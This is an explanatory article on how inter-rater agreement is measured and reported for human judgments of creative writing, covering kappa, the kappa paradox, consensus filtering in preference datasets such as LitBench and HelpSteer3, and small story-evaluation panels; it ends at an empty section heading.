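# How far people agree when they compare stories, poems and jokes

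## How agreement between raters is calculated

Inter-rater agreement is how closely people's judgments match when they judge the same things independently. It matters for claims that one story, poem or joke is better than another, because the usual evidence for such claims is a set of readers' choices. Many studies collect these choices by pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Papers report how often raters agree using half a dozen different statistics, so the same set of votes can appear as 90% in one paper and 0.44 in another.

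*Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025) includes two very short stories about a person who overhears the family cat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote the first freely. In it, the cat plots to trip its owner on the stairs with a hairball and ends up discussing terms over a saucer of milk. The model pieced the second together mostly from passages of human-written books. In that one, the cat mutters about destiny and ignorant peasants, and resents the name Mittens. Three readers scored 20 pairs made this way on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose that three readers get the simpler task of choosing one story from this pair, and that two choose the first and one chooses the second.

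### Counting matches

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer to the same pair. Three readers form three pairings, and in the cat example only one pairing agrees, so raw agreement is 33%. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe the usual method for more than two raters as calculating the share of matching pairings for each item, then averaging over the items.

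Some papers instead count the share of votes that match the majority, which gives a higher number. Two of the three votes on the cats match the majority, so the same result scores 67%, the lowest score possible with three readers and two possible answers.

A third measure, leave-one-out agreement, is how often a rater's answer matches the most common answer among the other raters. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it on 1,752 pairs of chat-model responses, each judged by four people, breaking ties for the most common answer at random. If four readers split 3–1 over a pair, each of the three in the majority matches the most common answer among the others and the fourth does not, so leave-one-out agreement is 75%. Raw agreement on the same votes is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs of readers agree. A 2–2 split gives 33% raw agreement but 0% leave-one-out agreement, because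 each reader disagrees with two of the other three.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters who toss coins will agree on about half of all pairs. Chance-corrected measures rescale raw agreement so that 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of them belong to the kappa family and share one formula:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa (κ) divides the agreement found beyond chance by the most that raters could have achieved beyond chance. A negative value means that raters agree less often than chance would predict. Unless raters agree perfectly, κ is lower than raw agreement.

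The chance term comes from multiplying the two raters' shares for each answer and adding the products. If there are two possible answers and each rater gives each one half the time, the chance term is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. The formula then simplifies to κ = 2A − 1, where A is raw agreement, so 75% raw agreement gives a κ of 0.5 and 60% gives 0.2. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) lists this simplified formula as "prevalence-and-bias-adjusted kappa", and some papers report its value in place of ordinary κ.

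The versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses how often each of them chooses each category. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters and pools their answers to get one overall share for each category. In a worked example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. One of them uses the first category 30 times and the other 40 times. Cohen's method puts chance agreement at 54% and κ at 0.348, while pooling puts them at 54.5% and 0.341. Assuming that both categories are equally likely gives a result of 0.40. Artstein and Poesio point out that papers claiming to extend Cohen's kappa to several raters often report Fleiss' version, but the gap between the two is usually as small as in this example, so the mix-up usually makes little difference.

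### When one answer dominates

Suppose two raters read the same 100 pairs of stories, each pair containing one human-written and one AI-written story. Both choose the human story in 85 pairs, both choose the AI story in 5, and they disagree on the other 10, so their raw agreement is 90%. If each rater chose the human story in five of those 10 pairs, each chose it 90 times overall, and chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Correcting for chance gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each rater had chosen human and AI stories equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would give κ = 0.80.

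Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, though there is a sensible reason for it. A third rater who picked the human story every time without reading would match each of the two careful readers on 90 pairs out of 100, as often as they match each other. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but kappa is 0 when one of the raters never reads the stories.

The size of the correction also depends on how the researcher records the answers. Studies commonly shuffle the order in which the two texts appear. If the researcher records each choice as "first" or "second" instead of "human" or "AI", each answer gets about half the votes, chance agreement falls to 50%, and the same choices give a κ of 0.80 instead of 0.44. Both values are legitimate. The 0.44 measures whether raters pick out the same exceptions to a general preference for human stories, while the 0.80 also counts that shared preference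 as agreement.

The effect is large in real data. Kowalska and colleagues used records of two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but almost every answer was yes, and κ was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the table to make yes and no about equally common while keeping the 53 agreements, κ rose to 0.77. They suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer, which in the original data was 94% for yes and 22% for no. The same calculation on the 100 story pairs gives 94% for the human story and 50% for the AI story. These two figures are probably the most informative way to describe agreement on those pairs.

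Pham and colleagues had three readers judge whether each of 30 stories fitted its prompt, and 92% of the answers were yes. Majority agreement was 0.92, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.04. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) reports a similar result for two automatic filters that screened 7,795 questions. The filters agreed on 87% of the questions, but kappa was 0.09 because one filter flagged 1,052 questions and the other flagged 87.

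*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots curves for several levels of rater accuracy, and the distortion from lopsided answers starts to show once one answer makes up more than 60% of the total. Kowalska and colleagues, who held raw agreement at 88% in their simulations, found κ fairly stable as long as one answer's share stayed between 25% and 75%. When answers are divided 95 to 5, chance agreement is 90.5%, so two raters who agree on 90% of items do slightly worse than chance.

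### What a divided readership implies

So far the raters' answers have been taken as given. It is also possible to start from the readership. Suppose a share p of all readers prefers the hairball story and the rest prefer the peasants. This division is the preference split. Draw two readers at random: both prefer the hairball with probability p × p, and both prefer the peasants with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Expected raw agreement is therefore

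A = p² + (1 − p)²

If 70% of raters prefer one text and 30% the other, two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). If the more popular text comes first about as often as second across the whole set of pairs, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16. A 90:10 split gives 82% agreement and a κ of 0.64. In both cases κ equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of raters who prefer the more popular text. κ looks small because it is the square of the winning margin, so a lead of 40 percentage points becomes 0.16.

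| Preference split on every pair | Two readers agree | κ | One reader matches the most common answer of three others | Best possible rate of predicting single votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 60:40 | 52% | 0.04 | 53% | 60% |
| 70:30 | 58% | 0.16 | 61% | 70% |
| 80:20 | 68% | 0.36 | 74% | 80% |
| 90:10 | 82% | 0.64 | 88% | 90% |
| 95:5 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 94% | 95% |

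κ can therefore be near zero even when the public has a clear favourite. If 70% of readers prefer one of two stories, two readers picked at random will still disagree 42% of the time. A panel's majority vote is much more consistent than one reader's answer. With the same 70:30 split, most of a 25-reader panel will choose the favourite about 98 times in 100. This consistency is called panel reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how it grows with the size of the panel.

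The last column of the table shows the highest accuracy possible when predicting an unknown reader's vote. If readers split 70:30 between two pieces, the best strategy is to pick the favourite every time, which is right 70% of the time. A critic or a computer program can't do better without knowing something about the particular reader.

Estimating the ceiling on predicting single votes from a published agreement figure is riskier, because different patterns of votes can produce the same average. Raw agreement of 75% could mean that readers split about 85:15 on every pair of texts, or that they were unanimous on half the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The ceiling is 85% in the first case and 75% in the second.

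### Ties and graded answers

A tie option adds a third answer, which lowers chance agreement. If all three answers are equally common, raters answering at random agree on a third of pairs instead of half. Raw agreement of 60% then gives a κ of 0.40, compared with 0.20 for a forced choice. In practice, raters seldom use the three answers equally. Lyu and colleagues allowed ties, and their raters chose a tie in only 4.9% of judgments. If the other judgments divide evenly between the two texts, chance agreement is about 45%, much closer to a half than to a third.

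Allowing ties can also raise or lower raw agreement, and it is hard to predict which. Two readers who find a pair equally good will agree half the time if they must choose, and every time if both may call a tie. But a reader with a faint preference and a reader with none, who might have chosen the same story under a forced choice, now count as disagreeing. The result also depends on how ties are scored. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They choose the same story in 60 and opposite stories in 20, both call a tie in 5, and in the other 15 one calls a tie while the other chooses. Agreement is 65% if a tie counts as an answer like any other, 72.5% if the 15 mixed cases get half credit, and 75% if every pair with a tie is dropped. All three rules are defensible, so if a paper reported this result without stating its rule, its figure would be uncertain by ten points.

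Weighted kappa makes the half credit systematic by having the researcher assign a penalty to each kind of disagreement. Opposite choices get a larger penalty than a disagreement in which one rater makes a choice and the other calls a tie. Artstein and Poesio give a similar example, with two opposed categories and a third in between. Two people agree on 88 of 100 items, and half of their 12 disagreements involve the middle category. Plain κ is 0.80, and counting those six disagreements at half weight raises it to 0.82. On longer scales, the penalty can be proportional to the distance between two scores (linear weights) or to the square of that distance (quadratic weights).

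Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to incomplete data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, writes it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher decides how to measure the distance between two answers, and different measures give different values of α for the same data. For plain choices, the distance is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ, which makes α almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. For numerical scores, the distance is often the squared difference, so a 6 and a 7 are 1 apart, while a 1 and a 7 are 36 apart. With squared differences, α depends on how much the scores for a single item vary relative to how much all the scores vary.

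The main practical reason to use alpha is that it works when some ratings are missing. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when every rater sees every item, and alpha when some raters don't see every item. They used alpha for their own survey, in which 80 people each answered ten of 50 questions. Pham and colleagues also used it for their 20 story pairs, where it ranged from 0.52 for creativity to 0.81 for language use. Those values come from scores on the 1-to-7 scale, so the forced-choice formula can't be used to conclude from the 0.52 that readers would have picked the same story 76% of the time.

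### "Fair", "moderate" and the other labels

Researchers often describe κ values in words, nearly always using the scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). On this scale, values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". They chose them without deriving them from data, to keep their wording consistent while they discussed one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

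Other authors use different thresholds. The 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes is "slight" on this scale and "poor" on two others that Kowalska and colleagues consulted. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures for language research, notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted and cites work that finds fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks. A University of York teaching page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, sensibly says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the judgments will be used.

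The labels for κ are strict when applied to stories and jokes. Under the even-answers formula, if four in five readers prefer the same text in each pair, κ is 0.36, which is labelled "fair". For "substantial" agreement, about 89% of readers must prefer the same text in every pair, and for "almost perfect" agreement, 95% must. These thresholds may suit a diagnosis, where the patient either has the disease or does not, but there is no obvious reason to expect as much agreement about which of two stories or jokes people prefer.

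### Comparing two published figures

Readers first need to know which statistic each paper used. If every pair split raters 70:30, one paper could report 58% (raw agreement), another 61% (leave-one-out with four raters), another 79% (votes matching the majority in a panel of three) and another 0.16 (κ). Converting between these figures requires the share of each answer, which many papers omit. For this reason, James warns that scores are not always comparable across measures.

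Measured agreement also depends on how many raters judged each pair, who they were, and how the researchers picked them. Lyu and colleagues tested 50 applicants on ten pairs in which one response was easily distinguishable as better, required at least nine correct answers, and hired 16. Such a test removes careless raters, but it may also remove careful raters with unusual standards.

Agreement figures from small samples are imprecise. If two raters agree on 15 of 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around that 75% runs from roughly 53% to 89%, so the true rate could be close to chance or close to unanimity. With 1,000 pairs, the interval narrows to about three points either side. For the 60 dogs, the interval around the κ of 0.18 ran from just below zero to 0.38. A ten-point difference between two small studies of fiction is therefore weak evidence that the readers or the genres differ.

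The agreement figure also depends on how ties are counted and which texts are paired, and the pairing probably affects it most. If a study pairs prize-winning stories with weak drafts, readers will split 95:5, and two readers picked at random will agree 90% of the time. The same readers would split 60:40 on pairs of competent drafts and agree only 52% of the time.

Finally, some researchers use consensus filtering, which means they drop dissenting raters or disputed pairs before publishing a dataset. If raters agree on 75% of pairs, discarding half of the disputed pairs raises the agreement rate to 86%, even though no rater's judgment has changed.

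## Labels built from votes or from filtered raters

Some of the largest collections of judgments about stories and jokes are almost useless for measuring how far people agree. In some, no reader compared the two texts in a pair. In others, several people did, but the data was filtered for consensus before release. Most of these datasets were built to train and test reward models, programs that predict which of two texts people will prefer. For that purpose, a clear answer for each pair matters more than a record of who disagreed.

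### Votes on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post story ideas, other users reply with stories, and readers can upvote the replies. One prompt asked for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In one reply, a singer takes a bow to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out shampoo and starts washing her hair. In another, Satan finally defeats God and smears his blood over the white walls of an asylum. The shampoo story got more upvotes, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) labelled it the better of the two.

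The researchers' test set has 2,480 pairs labelled by votes, drawn from 3,543 stories. They excluded stories that were very short, very long or had fewer than 10 upvotes. The two vote totals in a pair had to differ by at least 25% of the higher total. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the one with more votes was also the newer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often.

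These controls are sensible, but vote totals still don't record direct comparisons between stories. Suppose one story has 14 upvotes and the other has 10, which is close to the smallest gap the rules allow. Those totals give the same label however much the voters agreed. If the same 10 people upvoted both stories and four more upvoted only the first, then everyone who voted for just one story preferred the same one. If 24 different people voted, the split would be 58:42, and two different voters picked at random would agree only 49% of the time.

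Votes also depend on things other than the writing. Fein and colleagues mention social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. They also cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used upvotes on a much larger scale. They labelled 96,080 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 383,786 jokes from r/Jokes by whether their votes passed a threshold, with equal numbers on either side. Given one high-vote story and one low-vote story, their best model picked the high-vote one about 79% of the time. Correcting for 70 features that they considered irrelevant to quality lowered that figure by about five percentage points, so upvotes are partly predictable from features that have little to do with how good the story is.

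Spangher and colleagues call their labels "found" instead of "elicited", because they observed which texts people rewarded and never asked anyone to compare two texts. They acknowledge they can't separate shared taste from differences between individual raters, since only their data on academic peer review records what each rater thought. Labels for New Yorker cartoon captions often come from votes too.

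### LitBench's study of readers

Fein and colleagues did show people pairs of stories, but the stories came from AI models, not from Reddit. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A reward model trained on LitBench ranked the stories for each prompt, and readers compared the best-ranked story with the worst-ranked one. The readers were 46 crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) in the US and the UK, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. They chose the best-ranked story 57% of the time and the worst-ranked one 41% of the time.

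In the March 2026 conference version, Fein and colleagues changed these figures to 56.4% and 43.6%. The new figures add up to 100%, while the old ones added up to 98%. Leaving out the missing 2% or splitting it evenly would give about 58% and 42%, so the missing 2% can't fully explain the change. The rules for building the dataset and the number of test pairs stayed the same.

Both sets of figures measure how often a reader's choice matches the reward model's ranking, which puts almost no limit on how often two readers agree with each other. If every pair divided readers 56:44, two readers would agree 51% of the time. If readers were unanimous about every pair and the model picked their favourite in 56% of pairs, two readers would always agree. The published average would be the same in both cases. Agreement between readers could be calculated from the individual votes, since 10 readers of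 the same pair provide 45 pairings of readers to compare, but Fein and colleagues published only the averages.

In the first version, Fein and colleagues describe the 40% disagreement as "substantial head-room" for improving the model. Some of it probably is, but no single ranking can satisfy readers who disagree with each other about a pair, and the study doesn't show how often they did.

### Two annotators out of three

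WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Trained annotators read both texts in each pair. Ying, Li and colleagues built it for *Beyond Correctness* (2026) to test whether AI models can recognise good writing when neither text has an obvious fault. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request. The requests covered 51 categories, including fairy tales, poems, internet humour and less creative forms such as product manuals. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for faults such as bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

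Ying and colleagues had eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, score responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work good enough to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better and the scores differed by at least one point. They also rejected pairs with confounding factors such as a large difference in length.

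The two-out-of-three rule is weak because when three people have to choose between two texts, at least two will always agree, even if all three toss coins. It has an effect here only because annotators could give both responses the same score. The pairs are unusually clear because of the one-point gap. The winning English responses average 2.9 and the losing ones 1.6, so a typical pair compares a publishable response with one between formulaic and competent. Readers would probably agree about such pairs more often than about two competent stories.

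A pair of responses can still pass both tests when one annotator disagrees with the other two. If two annotators score the responses 3 and 1, and the third scores them 1 and 2, the average scores differ by exactly one point. Agreement on the retained pairs could therefore be anywhere from 33%, if only two of the three annotators agree on every pair, to 100%. Ying and colleagues measured agreement at the end of the annotators' eight-hour training, but they don't report the result, and they give no agreement figure for the full set of scores before filtering.

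Ying and colleagues describe the two responses in each pair as matched for length, but the winning English responses average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792. The annotators' preference for creative responses may partly have been a preference for longer ones.

### Keeping the three closest answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports very high agreement for NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 comparisons between chatbot responses. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

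The researchers then applied consensus filtering in two steps. For each pair, they kept only the three answers closest to each other. They removed the pair if even those three differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The κ values they report measure agreement among the answers left after both steps.

When five readers must each choose one of two stories, at least three will choose the same one. The first step keeps three matching answers, so it always produces 100% agreement. If the pair splits readers 70:30, two readers picked at random would agree only 58% of the time, and the three matching answers will favour the less popular story about one time in six.

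The effect is nearly as strong on a six-point scale. Suppose every annotator ignores the responses and picks one of the six answers at random. With five annotators, at least three always choose the same side of the scale, and answers on the same side are at most two points apart. The filter therefore removes no pairs, and the remaining answers have a quadratic-weighted κ of 0.89. With three annotators, the filter removes 72% of pairs, and κ for the rest is 0.83.

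| Answers left after filtering | Pairs | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general requests | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| HelpSteer3, languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.857 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences | 9,125 | 0.878 |
| Random answers, five per pair | hypothetical | 0.89 |
| Random answers, three per pair | hypothetical | 0.83 |

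The two hypothetical values are based on −1 and 1 being two points apart. If they are counted as one point apart, the values fall to 0.82 and 0.76, which is still high for random answers.

The real annotators were clearly not guessing. Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of how well such models pick the better response, and random labels could not have produced that result. But κ alone is poor evidence of the annotators' care, because after this filter even random guesses would produce a κ about as high. Wang and colleagues attribute the high values partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

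The table also can't show whether people agree about creative writing as much as about code. The general category, which presumably contains most of the requests for stories and poems, has almost the same κ as code. But the filter removes more pairs from whichever category people dispute more, which makes agreement on the remaining pairs look similar across categories. The share of pairs removed from each category would be a better guide.

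The lower figure for other languages, too, probably reflects how the answers were distributed rather than greater disagreement. A different company supplied those annotators, who more often gave answers near the middle of the scale. Bunched answers lower κ in the same way that lopsided ones do. Judging by the published spread of the answers, two annotators typically differed by about as much as they did on general requests.

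HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, gives some idea of agreement without the filter. Its preference release went through the same kind of filtering and has a κ of 0.878. For the related HelpSteer2 ratings, chance-corrected agreement is only 0.389 when every annotation is included. Filtering may well explain much of the difference, but how much is unclear from these figures, because annotators compared two responses for the preferences and scored each response separately for the ratings.

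### Accuracy on the labels is a different measurement

Researchers often describe a model's accuracy on such labels as its agreement with human preferences. On LitBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, and the best reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on similar Reddit pairs scored 78%. These figures measure how often a model predicts the outcome of a whole vote, so they are not comparable with how often two people agree.

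If readers split 70:30 on every pair and the label always names the favourite, a program that always picked the favourite would score 100%. A typical reader would match the label 70% of the time, and two readers would match each other 58% of the time. A model that scored 78% would be 8 points ahead of a typical reader, but it would still miss the favourite in more than a fifth of pairs. If readers split 95:5 instead, a typical reader would score 95%, and the same model would be 17 points behind.

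LitBench doesn't include a human score on the same pairs to show which of these is closer to the truth. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the Reddit pairs and found some hard to tell apart, but they report no score for their own choices.

The missing human score makes the results on WritingPreferenceBench hard to interpret too. Fourteen language models acting as judges matched its labels 53.9% of the time on average, while the best reward model reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training methods mainly teach models to detect errors, not to recognise creative quality. They may be right, but it would help to know how often a reader who had not contributed to the labels would match them. The judges' 53.9% would be a serious failure if such readers matched the labels 95% of the time, but unremarkable if they did so only 60% of the time.

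The same uncertainty applies when other researchers reuse the labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested AI judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench and found an average accuracy of 58%. They suggest that the task is difficult because creative writing depends on subjective preferences. That is plausible, but testing it would require individual annotators' scores.

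A high score on one set of labels is also a poor guide to performance on another. The LitBench reward model that scored 78% on Reddit pairs scored between 47% and 67% on five other sets of writing comparisons. Those sets mostly contain edited drafts and AI-written text, while LitBench contains complete stories by people, so the model may have learned what r/WritingPrompts readers like but little about other kinds of writing.

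### Reasons to filter, and what it costs

Filtering is useful because annotators misread instructions, get tired and click the wrong button. If four people strongly prefer one response and a fifth strongly prefers the other, the fifth may well have made a mistake. Testing an AI judge also requires pairs with a defensible answer, since marking the judge wrong on a pair that split people 51:49 would be close to arbitrary.

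LitBench provides some direct evidence that filtering helps. Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on two larger versions of their training data, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs instead of 43,827. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the control for posting time and at 70% without the control for length. Models trained without the length control also strongly favoured longer stories. The fully filtered data gave better results, but it had an advantage because the test pairs had passed through the same filters.

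The main drawback of filtering is that it treats a difference in taste the same as a mistake. In a group that mostly enjoys twist endings, a reader who prefers quiet ones will repeatedly be the outlier. Keeping only the three answers closest to each other will usually remove that reader's choice, even if it is thoughtful and consistent. Researchers who examined disagreements in HelpSteer2 found that many had causes other than careless annotation.

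If researchers filter out the pairs that people dispute, a collection of poems or jokes also loses many of its close comparisons, and readers appear to agree about the genre more than they really do. A reward model trained only on the remaining pairs has no examples of the comparisons that divide readers.

Researchers could provide both clean labels and a record of disagreement by releasing a filtered version of the data for training along with every original answer. They could also report what share of pairs the filter removed and how much annotators agreed before filtering.

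## Stories compared by small panels

Researchers who build story-writing programs often test a new one by asking two or three readers to choose the better of two stories, one from the new program and one from a rival. The reported agreement on overall preference, corrected for chance, ranges from 0.21 to 0.85, or from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Some of the lowest values come from carefully screened readers, so carelessness doesn't explain the range well. The quality gap between the two stories in a pair is a better explanation, although it doesn't fit every study.

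### Five hundred pairs, three readers

The largest of these tests is in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, by Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write better fiction by rewarding stories that won comparisons against the model's other attempts. Three native English speakers, all professionals with some involvement in creative writing, then read the same 500 pairs of stories, each with one story from the trained model and one from the model before training. One sample prompt asks for a chapter about a diplomatic envoy who slips away from official functions to walk the streets of a distant colony.

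The readers didn't know which model had written which story, and the order varied at random. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three made the same choice on 70.8% of pairs, and agreement between any two readers ranged from 76.8% to 84.8%. Fleiss' kappa for overall preference was 0.548, or "moderate".

These figures are roughly consistent with each other. The readers were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs and split 2–1 on the other 29.2%. A 2–1 split counts as one-third agreement, so raw agreement is 80.5%. Because 70.5% of votes went to the trained model, chance agreement is 58.4%, which gives a κ of about 0.53. If the researchers had recorded each choice as "first" or "second" instead of by model, the same votes would have given a κ of about 0.61.

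Raw agreement of 80.5% is what we would expect if readers split about 89:11 on every pair. That split is much more lopsided than the trained model's 70.5% share of the votes because the trained model's story wasn't the favourite in every pair. If it was the favourite in 76% of pairs, an 89:11 split would match both published figures.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Motwani and colleagues rank models with the Bradley–Terry model, which also shows how the quality gap affects agreement. It gives each text a strength, γ, and sets the probability that a reader prefers text i to text j at

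P = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Even when readers are equally careful, κ is higher when the two stories differ more in strength. If one story is twice as strong as the other, readers split 67:33 and κ is 0.11. If it is four times as strong, they split 80:20 and κ is 0.36. If it is 19 times as strong, they split 95:5 and κ is 0.81.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, chose to measure agreement on the comparison they expected to show the smallest differences in their study. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, wrote the next chapter of recently published novels in two ways, without further training for either. In one, it wrote the chapter directly from a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what should happen next. In the other, it first reasoned about this material and made a plan.

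Three readers who worked in creative writing judged 20 of these pairs, taking about half an hour over each. Fleiss' kappa for overall preference was 0.21. Gurung and Lapata screened the readers for time spent and for thoughtful written reasons, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

Gurung and Lapata didn't collect comparisons between chapters that were far apart in quality, because the results seemed obvious. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the 7B model's chapters to the 3B model's, and the novelist's real chapter to any model's. Raw agreement on such pairs would have been very high, but κ could have been close to 0 if the researchers recorded choices by author, or close to 1 if they recorded them by position.

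The highest values come from *STORYTELLER* (2025), which presents a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan a story's events before writing it. Native English speakers compared its stories with those of six rivals, with at least two people judging each pair. The description of this test doesn't give the number of pairs. Cohen's kappa varied widely with the rival:

| Rival | Average length of its stories | Human win rate for the planning program | Cohen's κ |
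|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the planner | 1,076 words | 91% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 5,173 words | over 80% | 0.81 |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | 1,578 words | over 80% | 0.73 |
| LongWriter-glm4-9b | 5,191 words | 83% | 0.66 |
| LongWriter-llama3.1-8b | 5,659 words | 79% | 0.60 |
| DOC v2, another planning program | 7,323 words | 82% | 0.59 |

The planning program won 84.33% of comparisons on average, which implies an average of between 85% and 86% against the two rivals without exact figures. Agreement therefore falls in roughly the same order as the win rate, as expected if readers agree more when the quality gap is wider. This support is weaker than it looks, because the win rates and the κ values come from the same choices. GPT-4o also judged the stories, and its judgments provide a better test because they measure the gap separately. In those judgments, the closest contest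 was against plain GPT-4o, which the planning program beat 63% of the time, yet human readers agreed most about those pairs.

The difference in length between the stories predicts agreement about as well as the win rate does. The planning program's stories average 7,594 words, and κ mostly falls as the rival's stories approach that length. The prompt asked plain GPT-4o for at least 3,000 words, but its stories were about a third of that length, so readers could see the difference without reading them. Qwen2 is the exception, with long stories and high agreement, but its stories repeat paragraphs, which is also easy to notice. Some of the "almost perfect" agreement may therefore reflect obvious faults and show little about whether readers share a taste in fiction.

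Even the lowest κ in the table, 0.59, represents a fair amount of agreement. Excluding ties, that κ and an 82% win rate mean that two readers chose the same story in about 88% of pairs if the researchers recorded choices by program, or about 79% if they recorded them by position. Motwani and colleagues' readers reached 80.5%, which is within that range.

### Where the quality gap does not fit

The gap between the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B was not obviously larger than the gap between Gurung and Lapata's two methods. In Gurung and Lapata's main evaluation, where one reader judged each of 20 pairs, the chapters with a plan won 12, lost 6 and tied 2, a 67% win rate excluding ties. Motwani and colleagues' trained model won 70.5%. If the size of the gap determined agreement, the two studies should have reported similar κ values, but one reported 0.21 and the other 0.548.

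Part of the difference may be that the stories in each of Motwani and colleagues' pairs were less alike. More than a thousand steps of training could change a model's writing in ways that a plan would not. Their panel's reading was also easier, because the pieces were self-contained. Gurung and Lapata's readers judged chapters of about 1,500 words as continuations of a novel they knew only from summaries and notes, and had to consider whether the characters stayed consistent. Each member of Motwani and colleagues' panel also compared 500 pairs from the same two models, which is plenty of time to settle on a consistent way of judging them.

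A clearer exception comes from Pham and colleagues, who compared freely written stories with ones stitched together from human-written books. On the 7-point scale, the stitched stories scored only 0.53 points higher for overall interest. Yet Krippendorff's alpha for that question was 0.73, which is high for two sets of stories with such similar averages.

The likely reason is that stitched stories vary a lot. Readers praised the inventive premises and dry humour of some and complained that others made no sense. In a separate test of 30 stitched stories, 71% of answers called the story coherent. If two writers take turns producing the better story, each wins half the time, even though readers could agree on every pair. The quality gap therefore has to be measured within each pair, because the average difference between two programs can be a poor substitute.

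The two kinds of story also differ in style much more than two chapters from the same model do, so a reader has something definite to like or dislike, even if the two kinds are about equally good on average. The α of 0.73 comes from scores, though, so it isn't directly comparable with the κ of 0.21.

To test automatic measures of creativity, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*) collected 150 plots by people, which they labelled creative, and 150 by language models, which they labelled uncreative. They built similar datasets of solutions to practical problems and of research papers. To check the labels, six graduate students picked the more creative item in 30 random pairs from each dataset, with two students judging each pair. Their choices matched the labels 73% of the time, an unremarkable result given that the gap in creativity should have been wide.

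With a result of 73%, the two students could have agreed on anywhere from 46% to 100% of pairs. The figure covers papers and practical problems as well as plots. It is much lower than the near-unanimous preference for human chapters that Gurung and Lapata found. The materials may explain the difference, since a plot summary leaves out most of what distinguishes a good novelist's prose. The students also had to say which item was more creative, and a reader may enjoy one plot more while finding another more original.

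The quality gap between stories explains why agreement among careful readers can vary so widely, and it fits the two extremes reasonably well. It is less useful for predicting agreement in a new study, because researchers usually know only the average gap between two programs. Differences in length, visible faults and the difficulty of the reading can affect agreement as much as the quality gap does.

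### How uncertain a kappa from 20 pairs is

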